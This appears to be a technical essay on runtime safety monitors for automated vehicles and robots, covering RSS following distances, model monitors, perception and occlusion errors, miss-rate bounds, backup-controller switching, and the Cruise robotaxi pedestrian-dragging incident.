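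Some manoeuvres break the proof's assumption that the car starts in the safe set. When another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the gap drops from safe to unsafe at once, whatever the follower did before. The same can happen when a leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, leaving the follower much too close to it. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is to blame, which may matter in court, but the follower still needs the same distance to stop.

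A wrong assumption does not necessarily cause a crash. The formula assumes that several unlikely things happen at once, and any that don't happen leave some margin. For example, if the follower has weak brakes but is cruising steadily, and the leader brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but below its maximum, the follower stops with 23 metres to spare. The danger comes when an assumption fails during the emergency that the rule was written for. Ice makes that combination more likely because it weakens the follower's braking and also makes emergencies ahead more common.

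If designers choose pessimistic numbers, the car must keep a much larger gap than it usually needs. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 m/s for many combinations of braking ability. It ranged from 1.4 metres, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader with poor ones, to 727 metres, for a follower on ice behind a leader that can stop almost instantly. A car that kept 727 metres on a dry summer road would be useless in traffic.

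Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as dry flat road or icy slope, and proving the rule separately for each. The car would then use the gap for the region it is in. The RSS example above falls in a region that requires 70.3 metres, and the version with weak brakes falls in one that requires 100.1, because each region uses its own worst values. This gives a tighter rule in good conditions, but the car may pick the wrong region. If it selects "dry road" on a patch of ice, the proof for dry road is correct but does not apply. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this. They want the uncertainty to be in the choice of region, where engineers can estimate it, rather than in the proof.

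### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters because these determine what one driver may expect of another. If the rule doesn't limit how hard the car in front can brake, for instance, the following car has to treat it as if it were standing still. At 90 kilometres an hour, that requires a gap of about 101 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

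The closest thing to an agreed list of these assumptions is IEEE 2846, a standard that the international engineering association IEEE published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). For a set of traffic scenarios, it sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider. The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, states that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. A company can therefore comply fully and still have a car that misjudges the distance to the vehicle ahead.

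IEEE's May 2026 status report (IEEE, 2026) listed an amendment to the standard, 2846a, that covers additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. In April 2025, IEEE had also published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, which offers ways to find suitable values or ranges for the assumptions. This suggests that much of the choice is still left to developers. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. The inventors of RSS had a rather different arrangement in mind, although companies that run automated cars probably know more than anyone about how other drivers behave around them.

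### Monitoring the assumptions

The system can help address these concerns by checking its own assumptions while it runs. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, concede that any model deviates from the real world and present a method that turns a verified model into checks for the running system. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use this method to place two monitors around a learned controller.

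The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns true if the proof covers that action. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on this work, gives an example in which the monitor always permits braking and tests only whether the car may accelerate. For a stationary obstacle, such a test can be the RSS formula with the leader's speed set to zero and the reaction time replaced by the time between two decisions.

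The model monitor takes the state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards. It returns true if the equations allow that change. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes for a tenth of a second at what should be 4 m/s². The equations predict a speed of 19.6 m/s. If the speed is 19.7 m/s, the brakes delivered only 3 m/s², and the monitor returns false.

The controller monitor and the model monitor cover different parts of the safety guarantee, *ctrl* and *plant* respectively. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a way to check before deployment whether a network could violate the controller monitor anywhere in the safe set. If it can't, the car doesn't need that monitor on the road. No analysis of the network can replace the model monitor, because the network contains no information about how the brakes will perform after deployment.

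Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. When the simulation matched the model, the controller trained with the monitors never crashed from any of the 12,848 starting states. Ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492 of them after 100,000 training steps. However, the safe controller fell so far behind that it lost the other car when it started from 12,375 of the states. It followed the car properly from only 473. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but their table shows the opposite.

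They then deliberately broke the model by shifting the position between the cars by two units with a probability of 5 per cent. The controller crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on how long it had trained. In a further test, the number rose from 3 to 41 as the probability increased from 5 to 50 per cent. The monitors no longer guaranteed zero crashes, though they still helped a great deal. The simulation was very simple, with only three possible actions, so the small numbers are weak evidence about real cars.

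When the system's behavior fails the model monitor's check, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lifts the restrictions and lets the controller choose any action, on the grounds that a wrong model gives no reason to trust the old list of safe ones. In a variant, the controller tries to return to conditions that the model describes, which reduced crashes from 41 to 34. A Simplex design would switch to its backup controller, but the proof for the backup may rest on the same wrong model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead proposes updating the equations, the control software and the proof together, so that the corrected model has its own guarantee.

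### What a model monitor catches, and when

Model monitors are best at catching errors that persist or grow gradually. Weakened brakes, a heavier load than the designers expected and a steady crosswind all leave traces in ordinary operation, long before an emergency. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, demonstrated this with a small four-rotor drone learning to fly up and down near the ground. Its safe set depended on a bound on disturbances, meaning all forces left out of the model. They then switched on a fan that the drone had never encountered. Without a check on the model, the draught could push the drone into the ground even though the safety layer was working as designed. With the check, the drone detected that its observations no longer fitted the bound and stayed out of the region where it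 could not trust its model.

Fisac and colleagues also worked out how much warning such a check can give. The model remains reliable for at least as long as the disturbance takes to reach its bound. If the measured push is 0.4 newtons inside the bound, and that gap can shrink by at most 0.8 newtons a second, the drone has at least half a second. But this calculation also assumes a limit on how fast conditions change, and a car's grip can change within a metre when it drives from dry asphalt onto ice.

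The more basic difficulty is that a model monitor needs the state after the action, so it can detect only that the model has already been wrong. In the RSS example, gentle driving may not reveal that the follower's brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². The first evidence may come when the driver ahead makes an emergency stop and the follower brakes hard. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds of braking to detect the weak brakes, it raises the alarm 0.7 seconds after the leader began to brake, with 59 metres still between the cars. The alarm is correct and prompt, but the follower has 29 metres less road than it needs to stop. The shortfall was the same before it began to brake, because it had been following too closely for its actual brakes.

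Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could apply its brakes now and then to check their strength, which would reveal a failed cylinder or badly worn pads. But a light test could not show how the brakes perform at their limit, and frequent hard tests would annoy passengers and endanger the traffic behind. A test on one stretch of road also doesn't measure the grip on the next. The follower cannot test the leader's brakes, so it learns how hard the leader can stop only when the leader does so.

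Noise delays the alarm further. When a system is partly random, one odd reading may be chance, so the monitor has to gather evidence. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, treat this as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the model at every step. As long as the model is right, no strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. A monitor that sounds the alarm at 20 therefore has at most that chance of ever giving a false alarm.

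One of their examples is a robot that climbs a hill and, according to its model, slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. Each slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by at most 1.75, so the alarm takes at least six steps even if the robot slips every time. If it slips on half its steps, which is enough to stop its progress, the alarm takes about 22 steps on average, even with the largest permitted bets. A stricter limit on false alarms makes the wait longer. The delay hardly matters for a robot on a gentle hill, but a car that needs several readings to recognise ice may have crossed the icy patch before the alarm sounds.

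Henzinger and colleagues try to detect the problem in advance. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time, and verifies that the barrier function is valid throughout it. This takes far less computation than checking the whole state space. With 100 grid points in each dimension, a six-dimensional system has a trillion points to check, while a single path through it has about 100. To be in time, the monitor must cover the time the system needs to reach safety plus two observation intervals, and it must finish within one interval. If a car takes four seconds to stop and observes the road every tenth of a second, its monitor would have to verify the next 4.2 seconds in less than 0.1 seconds.

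That would have been enough to catch a faulty barrier function before the car relied on it. But the guarantee requires the computed region to contain the car's actual path, and the monitor computes that region from past observations and a model of how the car moves. If the modeled brakes deliver 4 m/s² but the real ones deliver only 3 m/s², the actual path can leave the region, and the monitor may report no problem until that happens.

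## What the monitor can and cannot detect

A monitor applies its rule to an estimate of the world, so it can give a wrong verdict even when the rule is correct. In the earlier scene, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must keep 45 metres from a stopped car. If the true gap is 41 metres but the sensors report 46, the monitor lets the car continue, and checking the rule would reveal no mistake. Hunt and colleagues' proof holds only while errors in the estimate stay within a known limit.

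### How the estimate goes wrong

A missed object is the most serious error for a following-distance rule, because the monitor then has no gap to compare with the minimum. When nothing is detected, the monitor permits the plan, whether the lane is empty or detection failed. The outcome is the same as for a hazard that no rule covers, except that here the rule exists and would have worked if the object had been detected.

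Errors in measured distance do less harm when they are small. Suppose the sensors overstate every gap by 10 per cent. The monitor brakes when the measured gap is 45 metres, but the true gap is 41, and the car hits the stopped car at about 19 kilometres an hour. The rule's 2-metre margin covers an overstatement of about 4 per cent. If the sensors understate the gap, the car brakes too early, which delays it but rarely causes a collision with the car ahead.

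The size of the error can also change during an encounter. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) models an aircraft on final approach while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The perception software often misplaces the vehicle from far away and becomes much more accurate as the aircraft gets closer. The monitor's information is therefore most accurate when the aircraft has the least room to abort the landing.

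Even accurate observations reach the monitor late and with inexact time stamps because they pass through sensors, converters and networks, according to *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024). *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) gives the maximum delay for a monitor of robot software as the time a change takes to show up in the data, plus the longest gap between samples, plus the time needed to report the result. If each of these is 0.1 seconds, the monitor may be 0.3 seconds late, in which time a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres. This limit holds only if the data is complete, and a violation can remain undetected indefinitely if one piece of information never arrives.

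Some monitors for learned robot controllers raise the alarm late even when their data arrive on time. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one test condition, every real monitor raised the alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the episodes that had both an alarm and such a moment. According to the paper, this moment often came early, so a late alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor was slow.

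Occlusion can lead to an error even when every sensor is working perfectly. No camera or lidar can measure a car hidden behind a lorry, so "no vehicle detected" is a correct report only about the part of the road in view. The error occurs if the monitor treats the rest of the road as empty.

### Ideal and cautious monitors

Hidden Markov models make it possible to calculate how well a monitor could do with the information it receives. In these models, a system moves between states with certain probabilities, and an observer receives only signals that depend on the state. In an example from van der Maas and Junges (2025), *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, a car is on a dry road, on an icy patch, or off the road. Its sensor identifies a dry road correctly but reads "icy" both on the ice and off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left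 the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or about 59 per cent.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define the ideal monitor as the one whose risk estimates have the smallest average squared error. For a sequence of observations τ, its estimate is

M\*(τ) = E[r(π) | τ].

Here π is the path of states the system actually took, and r(π) is the probability that the system will violate its safety requirement within a set number of steps. The average covers every path that could have produced τ, each weighted by its probability.

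Suppose the risk is 1 when the car is off the road and 0 when it is on the road. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the ideal monitor's estimate is 13/22, although the true risk is always 0 or 1. If the alarm threshold is 1/4, the alarm sounds after the second icy reading, and in 41 per cent of these cases the car is still on the road. After one icy reading there is no alarm, although one car in ten has already left the road. To avoid these errors, the car needs a sensor that can distinguish the two situations, because both can produce the same readings and a better algorithm would not help.

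A monitor is cautious if its risk estimate is at least as high as the ideal monitor's for every sequence of observations. Skurka and colleagues build one by using simulated runs to learn a range of probabilities for each transition, then taking the highest risk those ranges allow. If the risk after one icy reading is between 5 and 30 per cent, the monitor uses 30 and sounds the alarm. It catches the one car in ten that has left the road but also raises nine false alarms.

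This definition measures caution against the ideal monitor, not against what has actually happened. A monitor that gave a range of 5 to 20 per cent would still count as cautious, yet it would raise no alarm for the car that has left the road. The guarantee also requires the true probabilities to lie within the learned ranges, so it depends on how closely the simulation matches the real system.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to any monitor with ambiguous observations. Imagine an object on the road at dusk that may be a plastic bag or a rock. Let α be the probability that the layer lets the car drive on when the object is a rock, and β the probability that it refuses when the object is a bag. Let d measure how much the observations differ between the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to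 1 if they are always distinguishable. Then

α + β + d ≥ 1.

If d is 0.2 and the layer lets the car drive on for 95 per cent of bags, it must also do so for at least 75 per cent of rocks. This limit holds for any type of sensor. A design can still be safe if the layer chooses an action that is acceptable for both bags and rocks, such as slowing down and steering round the object.

### Why repeated looks do not remove misses

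Driving software examines the road many times a second, which makes it less likely to miss an object unless the detector misses that object in every frame. If a detector misses an object in 10 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in five frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if 1 object in 1,000 is invisible to the detector in every frame, perhaps because its colour matches the background, the miss rate after five frames is slightly above 1 in 1,000, and more frames cannot bring it below 1 in 1,000.

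A detector with a per-frame miss rate of 10 per cent could be missing either every object in a random tenth of frames or the same tenth of objects in every frame. After five frames, the random misses would leave 1 object in 100,000 undetected, whereas the persistent ones would leave 1 in 10. Engineers can distinguish the two cases only by counting encounters with many different objects instead of frames.

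Most detectors probably fall between these extremes. Later frames contain new information because a nearer object fills more of the image, but successive frames share the same lighting and viewing angle, and the same neural network processes them. A network that never learned to recognise an overturned lorry may miss it until the car is very close. In the extreme case, an object and an empty road produce identical observations, and Wan and colleagues' d remains zero however many observations the monitor collects.

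Repeated attempts can increase the risk that a gate accepts a dangerous plan. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5 per cent of dangerous plans, and the planner submits a new plan after each rejection. If every plan is dangerous and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts one is 40 per cent within 10 attempts and 92 per cent within 50. Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate instead compute the set of actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. The planner can then submit any number of plans without raising the risk.

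Sylvester Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an unreliable sensor. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), Kaczmarek's model uses a measured miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of detection delays to limit the probability of failure over a fixed period. A simplified calculation shows why the model should include delay. If a monitor misses 1 per cent of demands and responds too late to 2 per cent of the others, it fails to respond in time to about 3 per cent of all demands. Over 20 independent demands, the probability of at least one such failure is about 45 per cent.

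Independence is a strong assumption here, because a car that passes the same roadworks every evening may meet the same undetectable barrier 20 times. Deliberate attacks are even harder to describe with rates, because an attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make a safe and an unsafe situation look identical to the monitor.

### Shared and separate sensors

Suppose a planner and its monitor both take their list of objects from one camera and one neural network. If the network misses a stopped car, the planner maintains speed, which creates a demand on the monitor to intervene. But the monitor receives the same list, so it finds no vehicle in the lane and permits the plan. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single error both creates the danger and disables the protection. The monitor may still catch many of the planner's other mistakes, such as braking too late for a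 car that the network did detect.

Separate sensing lets the monitor catch misses as well. A radar can measure the gap to the stopped car even if the camera's network fails to recognise it. The benefit depends on what the two systems still share. A second camera protects against a broken lens but not against darkness, and if both cameras feed the same network, any gaps in its training affect both. Even different kinds of sensor are not fully independent, because wet snow can cover a radar and a camera at the same time.

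*Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, Dey and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from Intel's research laboratories that runs the safety layer on a second channel, beside the main driving software. A planning monitor applies RSS, the following-distance rules described earlier. A perception monitor uses simple sensor checks to protect those rules from common errors in their input data.

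*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a backup controller with separate sensing. A neural network estimates the vehicle's position from camera images, and the monitor computes an anomaly score from the same images. When the score is too high, the backup controller takes over and uses only other measurements, such as the vehicle's speed. The planner always keeps the vehicle in a state from which the backup controller can reach safety using those measurements alone, for example by stopping.

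Once the backup is in control, errors in the camera's estimates don't matter, however large they become. But the alarm still has to come in time, and it relies on the same images that caused the network's errors. Sinha and colleagues also assume that the other measurements are always accurate.

### A bound on missed alarms

Sinha and colleagues derive a bound on how often their monitor misses a fault. A fault occurs when the error in the position estimate exceeds what the controller can tolerate, and the monitor misses it if no alarm has sounded by then. The bound is

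P(miss | fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′).

The designers choose the error level δ. The number n counts the calibration runs that contained a fault, so runs without one don't help. TV(P, P′) measures how much the faults in calibration differ from those in deployment, on the same 0-to-1 scale as d above.

To calibrate the monitor, engineers record the anomaly score at the first fault in each run. Suppose 99 runs contained a fault and δ is 5 per cent. If a new fault arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The alarm sounds unless the score is among the lowest five, so the monitor misses about 5 per cent of faults, which is within the bound of 6 per cent. This holds even if the anomaly score is a poor indicator of faults, but the monitor will then raise more false alarms.

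Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that had to stay on a runway while taxiing. They trained the aircraft's network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the weather in the tests could turn to rain or snow. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every error level they tried, and false alarms were close to zero even with a bound of 5 per cent. With a bound of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. It would have left the runway in more than 80 per cent of the runs that the alarm stopped, had they continued.

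To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 faults, engineers need at least 1,000 calibration runs with a fault, even if conditions never change. With fewer runs, the method can meet this target only by sounding the alarm all the time.

More calibration data doesn't help if deployment brings new kinds of fault. Suppose a fifth of the faults after deployment come from glare, which never occurred during calibration, and the rest are as before. The difference term is then 20 per cent. The table shows the bound for three amounts of calibration data.

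| Calibration runs with a fault | δ | 1/(n + 1) | TV(P, P′) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| 99 | 5% | 1% | 20% | 26% |
| 999 | 5% | 0.1% | 20% | 25.1% |

Using about fifty times as much data lowers the bound by only 5 percentage points. The real miss rate can come close to these figures. If glare always produces low anomaly scores, the monitor misses all the glare faults and about 5 per cent of the others, or 24 per cent in total. If glare produces high scores, the monitor may catch all the glare faults, but the designers can't know this without testing in glare.

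Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tightly bound the difference term without further assumptions. It is zero if the environment stays the same and the engineers collect the calibration data with the same controller, triggering the backup exactly when a fault occurs. The runway tests met these conditions, so they support the calibration method but don't show how it would perform in a new environment. *RESCUE* reports a robot monitor whose calibration carried over badly, although the problem was false alarms rather than misses. The false alarm rate was 26.5 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent.

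### Road users that no sensor can detect

Better calibration can't reveal a car hidden behind a lorry, so Gassmann and colleagues make the safety layer assume one may be there. The software combines the sensors' field of view with a map to find the hidden parts of each lane. At the edge of each hidden part, it places virtual vehicles with speeds ranging from zero to, for example, the speed limit. It applies RSS to them as if they were real and restricts the car's movements accordingly. The chosen action is therefore acceptable whether or not a vehicle is there, which is one of the options Wan and colleagues' theorem does not rule out.

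The remaining risk depends on what the designers assume about hidden vehicles. If the car had to assume that a stationary vehicle was just out of sight on a motorway bend, it would have to slow down sharply, although nearly all real vehicles there are moving. Gassmann and colleagues therefore used highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, to estimate how slowly a hidden vehicle might reasonably be moving. A vehicle was at least 20 kilometres an hour slower than the one behind it in at most 1.2 per cent of cases. Their assumed speed for a hidden vehicle falls from 87 kilometres an hour at a confidence level of 99.73 per cent to 68 at 99.99 per cent and 20 at 99.9999 per cent. The last level allows for one exception in a million, which is hard to establish from recordings of ordinary traffic.

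These choices greatly affect how much visible road the car needs. At 90 kilometres an hour, the following car in the earlier RSS example would need 64 metres if the designers assume the hidden vehicle is travelling at 87, 78 metres if they assume 68, and 99 metres if they assume 20. Suppose they choose 87, and a lorry has broken down just beyond the visible 64 metres. In the formula's worst case, the car hits the lorry at just over 60 kilometres an hour, even though every sensor and rule has worked as intended.

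A lower assumed speed reduces this risk but usually slows traffic. Gassmann and colleagues add that conservative RSS settings might even make the car more useful in some situations with hidden traffic. They don't try to cover everything that could be out of sight. They mention a wrong-way driver as a possible worst case, but the method assumes that hidden drivers behave reasonably. The virtual objects they describe are all vehicles that follow lanes, so they don't represent a child who runs out from between parked vans.

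## When an intervention comes too late or does harm

The safety layer can fail even when the monitor correctly detects a danger. The backup controller may have too little room left to avoid it, or its action may itself cause harm. Designers therefore have to decide when the layer should take over, what state it should leave the system in, and how it should hand control back.

### The moment to take over

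Many times a second, a switching layer measures the system's state and receives the learned controller's proposed action. It predicts the state that this action would lead to by the time the backup controller could take over, and checks whether the backup could still recover from there. If it could, the layer allows the action; otherwise, the backup takes over at once, while the system is still in the safe set.

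The car approaching a stopped car at 20 metres per second stops 2 metres short if the backup takes over at a gap of 45 metres. If the backup takes over half a second later, at 35 metres, the car travels another 10 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the stopped car at 36 kilometres an hour. A full second's delay raises the impact speed to 53 kilometres an hour. Any delay in detection also reduces the distance left for braking.

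Switching early avoids this but overrides actions that would have been safe. In the same scene, the planner could change lanes with 50 metres to spare, but a layer that took over at 60 metres would brake hard for a car the planner was about to pass. The ideal boundary lies just inside the edge of the safe set, with enough margin for delays and errors, but designers rarely know exactly where that edge is.

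### Learning the boundary from costs

Lazarus and colleagues let a computer learn the boundary for their parachute-equipped drone by trial and error in a simulator. The drone had to follow a planned path inside a box-shaped corridor in random wind, and without a safety layer it left the corridor on about a quarter of its flights. The learning program lost 1 point when the drone left the corridor and a smaller amount, α, when it opened the parachute.

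α sets the level of risk at which the layer opens the parachute. If the layer decides only once and the parachute always keeps the drone inside the corridor, opening it incurs a penalty of α, and flying on incurs an expected penalty equal to the probability of leaving the corridor. The layer should therefore open the parachute when that probability exceeds α, which is a 20 per cent risk if α is 0.2. In practice the layer can also wait and decide a moment later, which makes the calculation harder and is one reason to use a learning program.

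Lazarus and colleagues used a simple rule rather than a deep neural network because the layer itself had to be easy to verify. The rule is a weighted sum of the drone's distance from the edges of the corridor, its speed and the wind, plus a term that records whether the parachute is already open. At first the learning program opened the parachute on every flight. It learned by trying random actions, and because one random deployment ends a mission of hundreds or thousands of steps, its training included hardly any completed flights. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training on flights controlled by a simpler rule, which opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge.

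The learned rule gave a better trade-off between deployments and staying in the corridor than any fixed distance tested. This makes sense because a drone flying parallel to the edge is in much less danger than one flying straight at it from the same distance. But the simulated parachute affected only vertical motion, so the results don't show how far the wind would carry a real one sideways. A drone that opens its parachute just inside the boundary may still land outside it.

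### Computing the boundary from physics

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the boundary in advance. Their wheeled robot is meant to deliver parcels along pavements and must stay within 1.0 metre of its planned path. For each backup controller, they computed which combinations of sideways error and heading it could correct without exceeding that limit. These combinations depend on how sharply the path curves, so the robot selects the precomputed sets that match the path ahead.

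Their layer can choose between two backup controllers. The slower one can recover from a larger region, while the faster one usually gets the robot back to its path sooner. The learned controller's action goes ahead if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. In simulations, having both backups let a deliberately faulty controller deviate slightly further before the layer took over, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with either backup alone.

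In those simulations the robot behaved exactly as the equations predicted, and looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. The physical robot was much harder to control. Jäger and colleagues drove it round circles of three sizes, with each backup alone and with both together, and injected 5 to 10 faults in each of the nine setups. The table totals the results for each look-ahead time.

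| Look-ahead time (s) | Takeovers by the backup | Times beyond 1.0 m | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

According to the proof, the robot would stay within one metre of its path, but with the shortest look-ahead it strayed more than 11 metres. The computed regions did not account for wheel slip, motor delays or limits on acceleration. A longer look-ahead compensates for these omissions by making the layer act earlier, but the team found the right value by experiment, without a proof. All three violations with a half-second look-ahead occurred when both backups were in use, so this arrangement, which gave the main controller more freedom, also left less margin for errors in the model.

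The team then used the layer with a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an urban test track. The backup took over three times, for about a second at most, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of each run, which the team attributed to breaks in the planned path. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. The team doesn't report how the network drove without the layer, so it is unclear whether any of the three takeovers prevented a violation.

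### Rapid alternation and filters with no way out

A layer that can hand control back may switch back and forth repeatedly. For example, a backup might take over when a robot is 60 centimetres off its path and return control at 59. If the learned controller keeps steering away from the path, the two may alternate several times a second. Filters can also switch rapidly near the edge of the safe set, where tiny changes in the measured state turn a constraint on and off. According to Jäger and colleagues, this chattering makes control jerky and wears out motors and other actuators.

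The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. If the backup keeps control until the robot is within 20 centimetres of its path, the robot has to drift another 40 centimetres before the next takeover. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is in a small region around the path. They also allow a switch between backups only if the new one has a shorter maximum recovery time, which limits the number of switches during a recovery. Tightening the return region by up to 20 per cent had no systematic effect in their simulations, probably because the region was already well inside the takeover boundary.

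Hysteresis slows the switching between controllers but doesn't remove its cause. If the learned controller still has the same fault when it gets control back, it will head for the boundary again. In one physical-robot setup, the backup took over 28 times although the team had injected at most 10 faults. It must have intervened repeatedly during the same fault, or when there was no fault. A one-way switch such as the parachute can't switch back and forth, but a single false alarm ends the flight.

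Another problem arises when no action satisfies all of a filter's rules. For example, a robot may have to stay half a metre from each of two people in a corridor. It can obey either rule alone, but if the people stand too close together, it can't pass between them while obeying both. If the filter checks only the next step, it may let the robot move forward until it can no longer stop. Limits on braking or steering can also leave no action that satisfies every rule, as with the worn brakes in the barrier-function example.

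When no command satisfies every rule, the software still has to send one to the motors. It could repeat the last command, relax the least important rule or hand over to a backup controller, and designers have to choose among these in advance. They face the same choice for a filter that can't finish its calculation in time. Jäger and colleagues prefer switching controllers over filtering commands, partly for this reason. Their layer lets the main controller continue only while a specific backup has a precomputed way to recover.

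### When false interventions outweigh the benefit

A cautious boundary can cause crashes, such as rear-end collisions after unnecessary braking. A layer's net effect on risk depends on how often it prevents harm and how often it causes harm.

Suppose demands arise once per 100,000 kilometres and the layer's coverage is 0.9. Over a million kilometres there are 10 demands, and the layer averts 9 crashes. Suppose also that the layer intervenes falsely once per 1,000 kilometres, and that each false intervention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. The 1,000 false interventions over the same distance then cause 1 crash on average. The layer reduces the total from 10 crashes to 2.

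If the layer intervenes falsely once per 100 kilometres, it still averts 9 crashes but causes 10. The total rises from 10 to 11, so the layer does slightly more harm than good, provided the crashes are equally severe. In general, the layer helps when

λ × C × S₁ > f × r × S₂,

where λ is the rate of demands, C the coverage, f the rate of false interventions and r the chance that one of them causes a crash. S₁ and S₂ are the average severities of the crashes it averts and causes. With equal severities and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even point is one false intervention per 111 kilometres.

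The crashes a layer averts and the ones it causes often differ in severity. If the averted crashes are ten times as severe, the break-even point moves to one false intervention per 11 kilometres. Even then, the layer may hurt people other than those it benefits. A false stop can injure someone in the car behind who never chose to rely on the layer.

The same calculation applies to any proposed improvement. Raising coverage from 0.90 to 0.95 would avert another half a crash per million kilometres. But if the more sensitive monitor also produced more than 500 additional false interventions over that distance, the car would become more dangerous. This test gets stricter as the learned controller improves, because demands become rarer while false interventions may continue at the same rate.

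### Stopping places that are not safe

Many backup controllers end by stopping the system, on the assumption that a stationary machine is safe. A car is not safe if it stops in a motorway lane, on a level crossing or in a burning tunnel. Engineers call the intended end state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term suggests more safety than its definition requires. Under SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

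Moving to a better stopping place can be dangerous too. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) commissioned and published an investigation report, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise supplied the data and blacked out parts of the analysis as confidential. Koopman recommends assuming that the report presents the company as favourably as possible.

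The pedestrian was crossing against a red signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her in the next lane. About five seconds before the taxi reached her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan threw her into the taxi's lane, and the taxi hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour.

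The taxi braked too late. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the woman landed in the lane, would have prevented the collision, but the software gave the command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the first impact. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the taxi had more than two seconds to begin braking.

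### From a side impact to a pullover

The worse failure came after the taxi had stopped. Its collision detection system used the tracked positions of objects just before the impact to work out which part of the car had been hit. The bumper had struck the pedestrian from the front, but the laser sensors that supplied those positions detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, because the taxi's own body hid the rest of her. The system therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

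The taxi's software responded to a side impact by pulling over to stop at the edge of the outermost lane, whereas it would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a person. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept its position as the required stopping place. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the taxi moved off and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout.

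The error that mattered was in the estimate of the pedestrian's location. Better recognition would not have changed this decision because, according to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the collision protocol treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person and responded as if a person had been hit. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the usual sense. In the terms used earlier, however, the layer was faulty because it had a response for a frontal collision, but a wrong estimate kept it from using that response.

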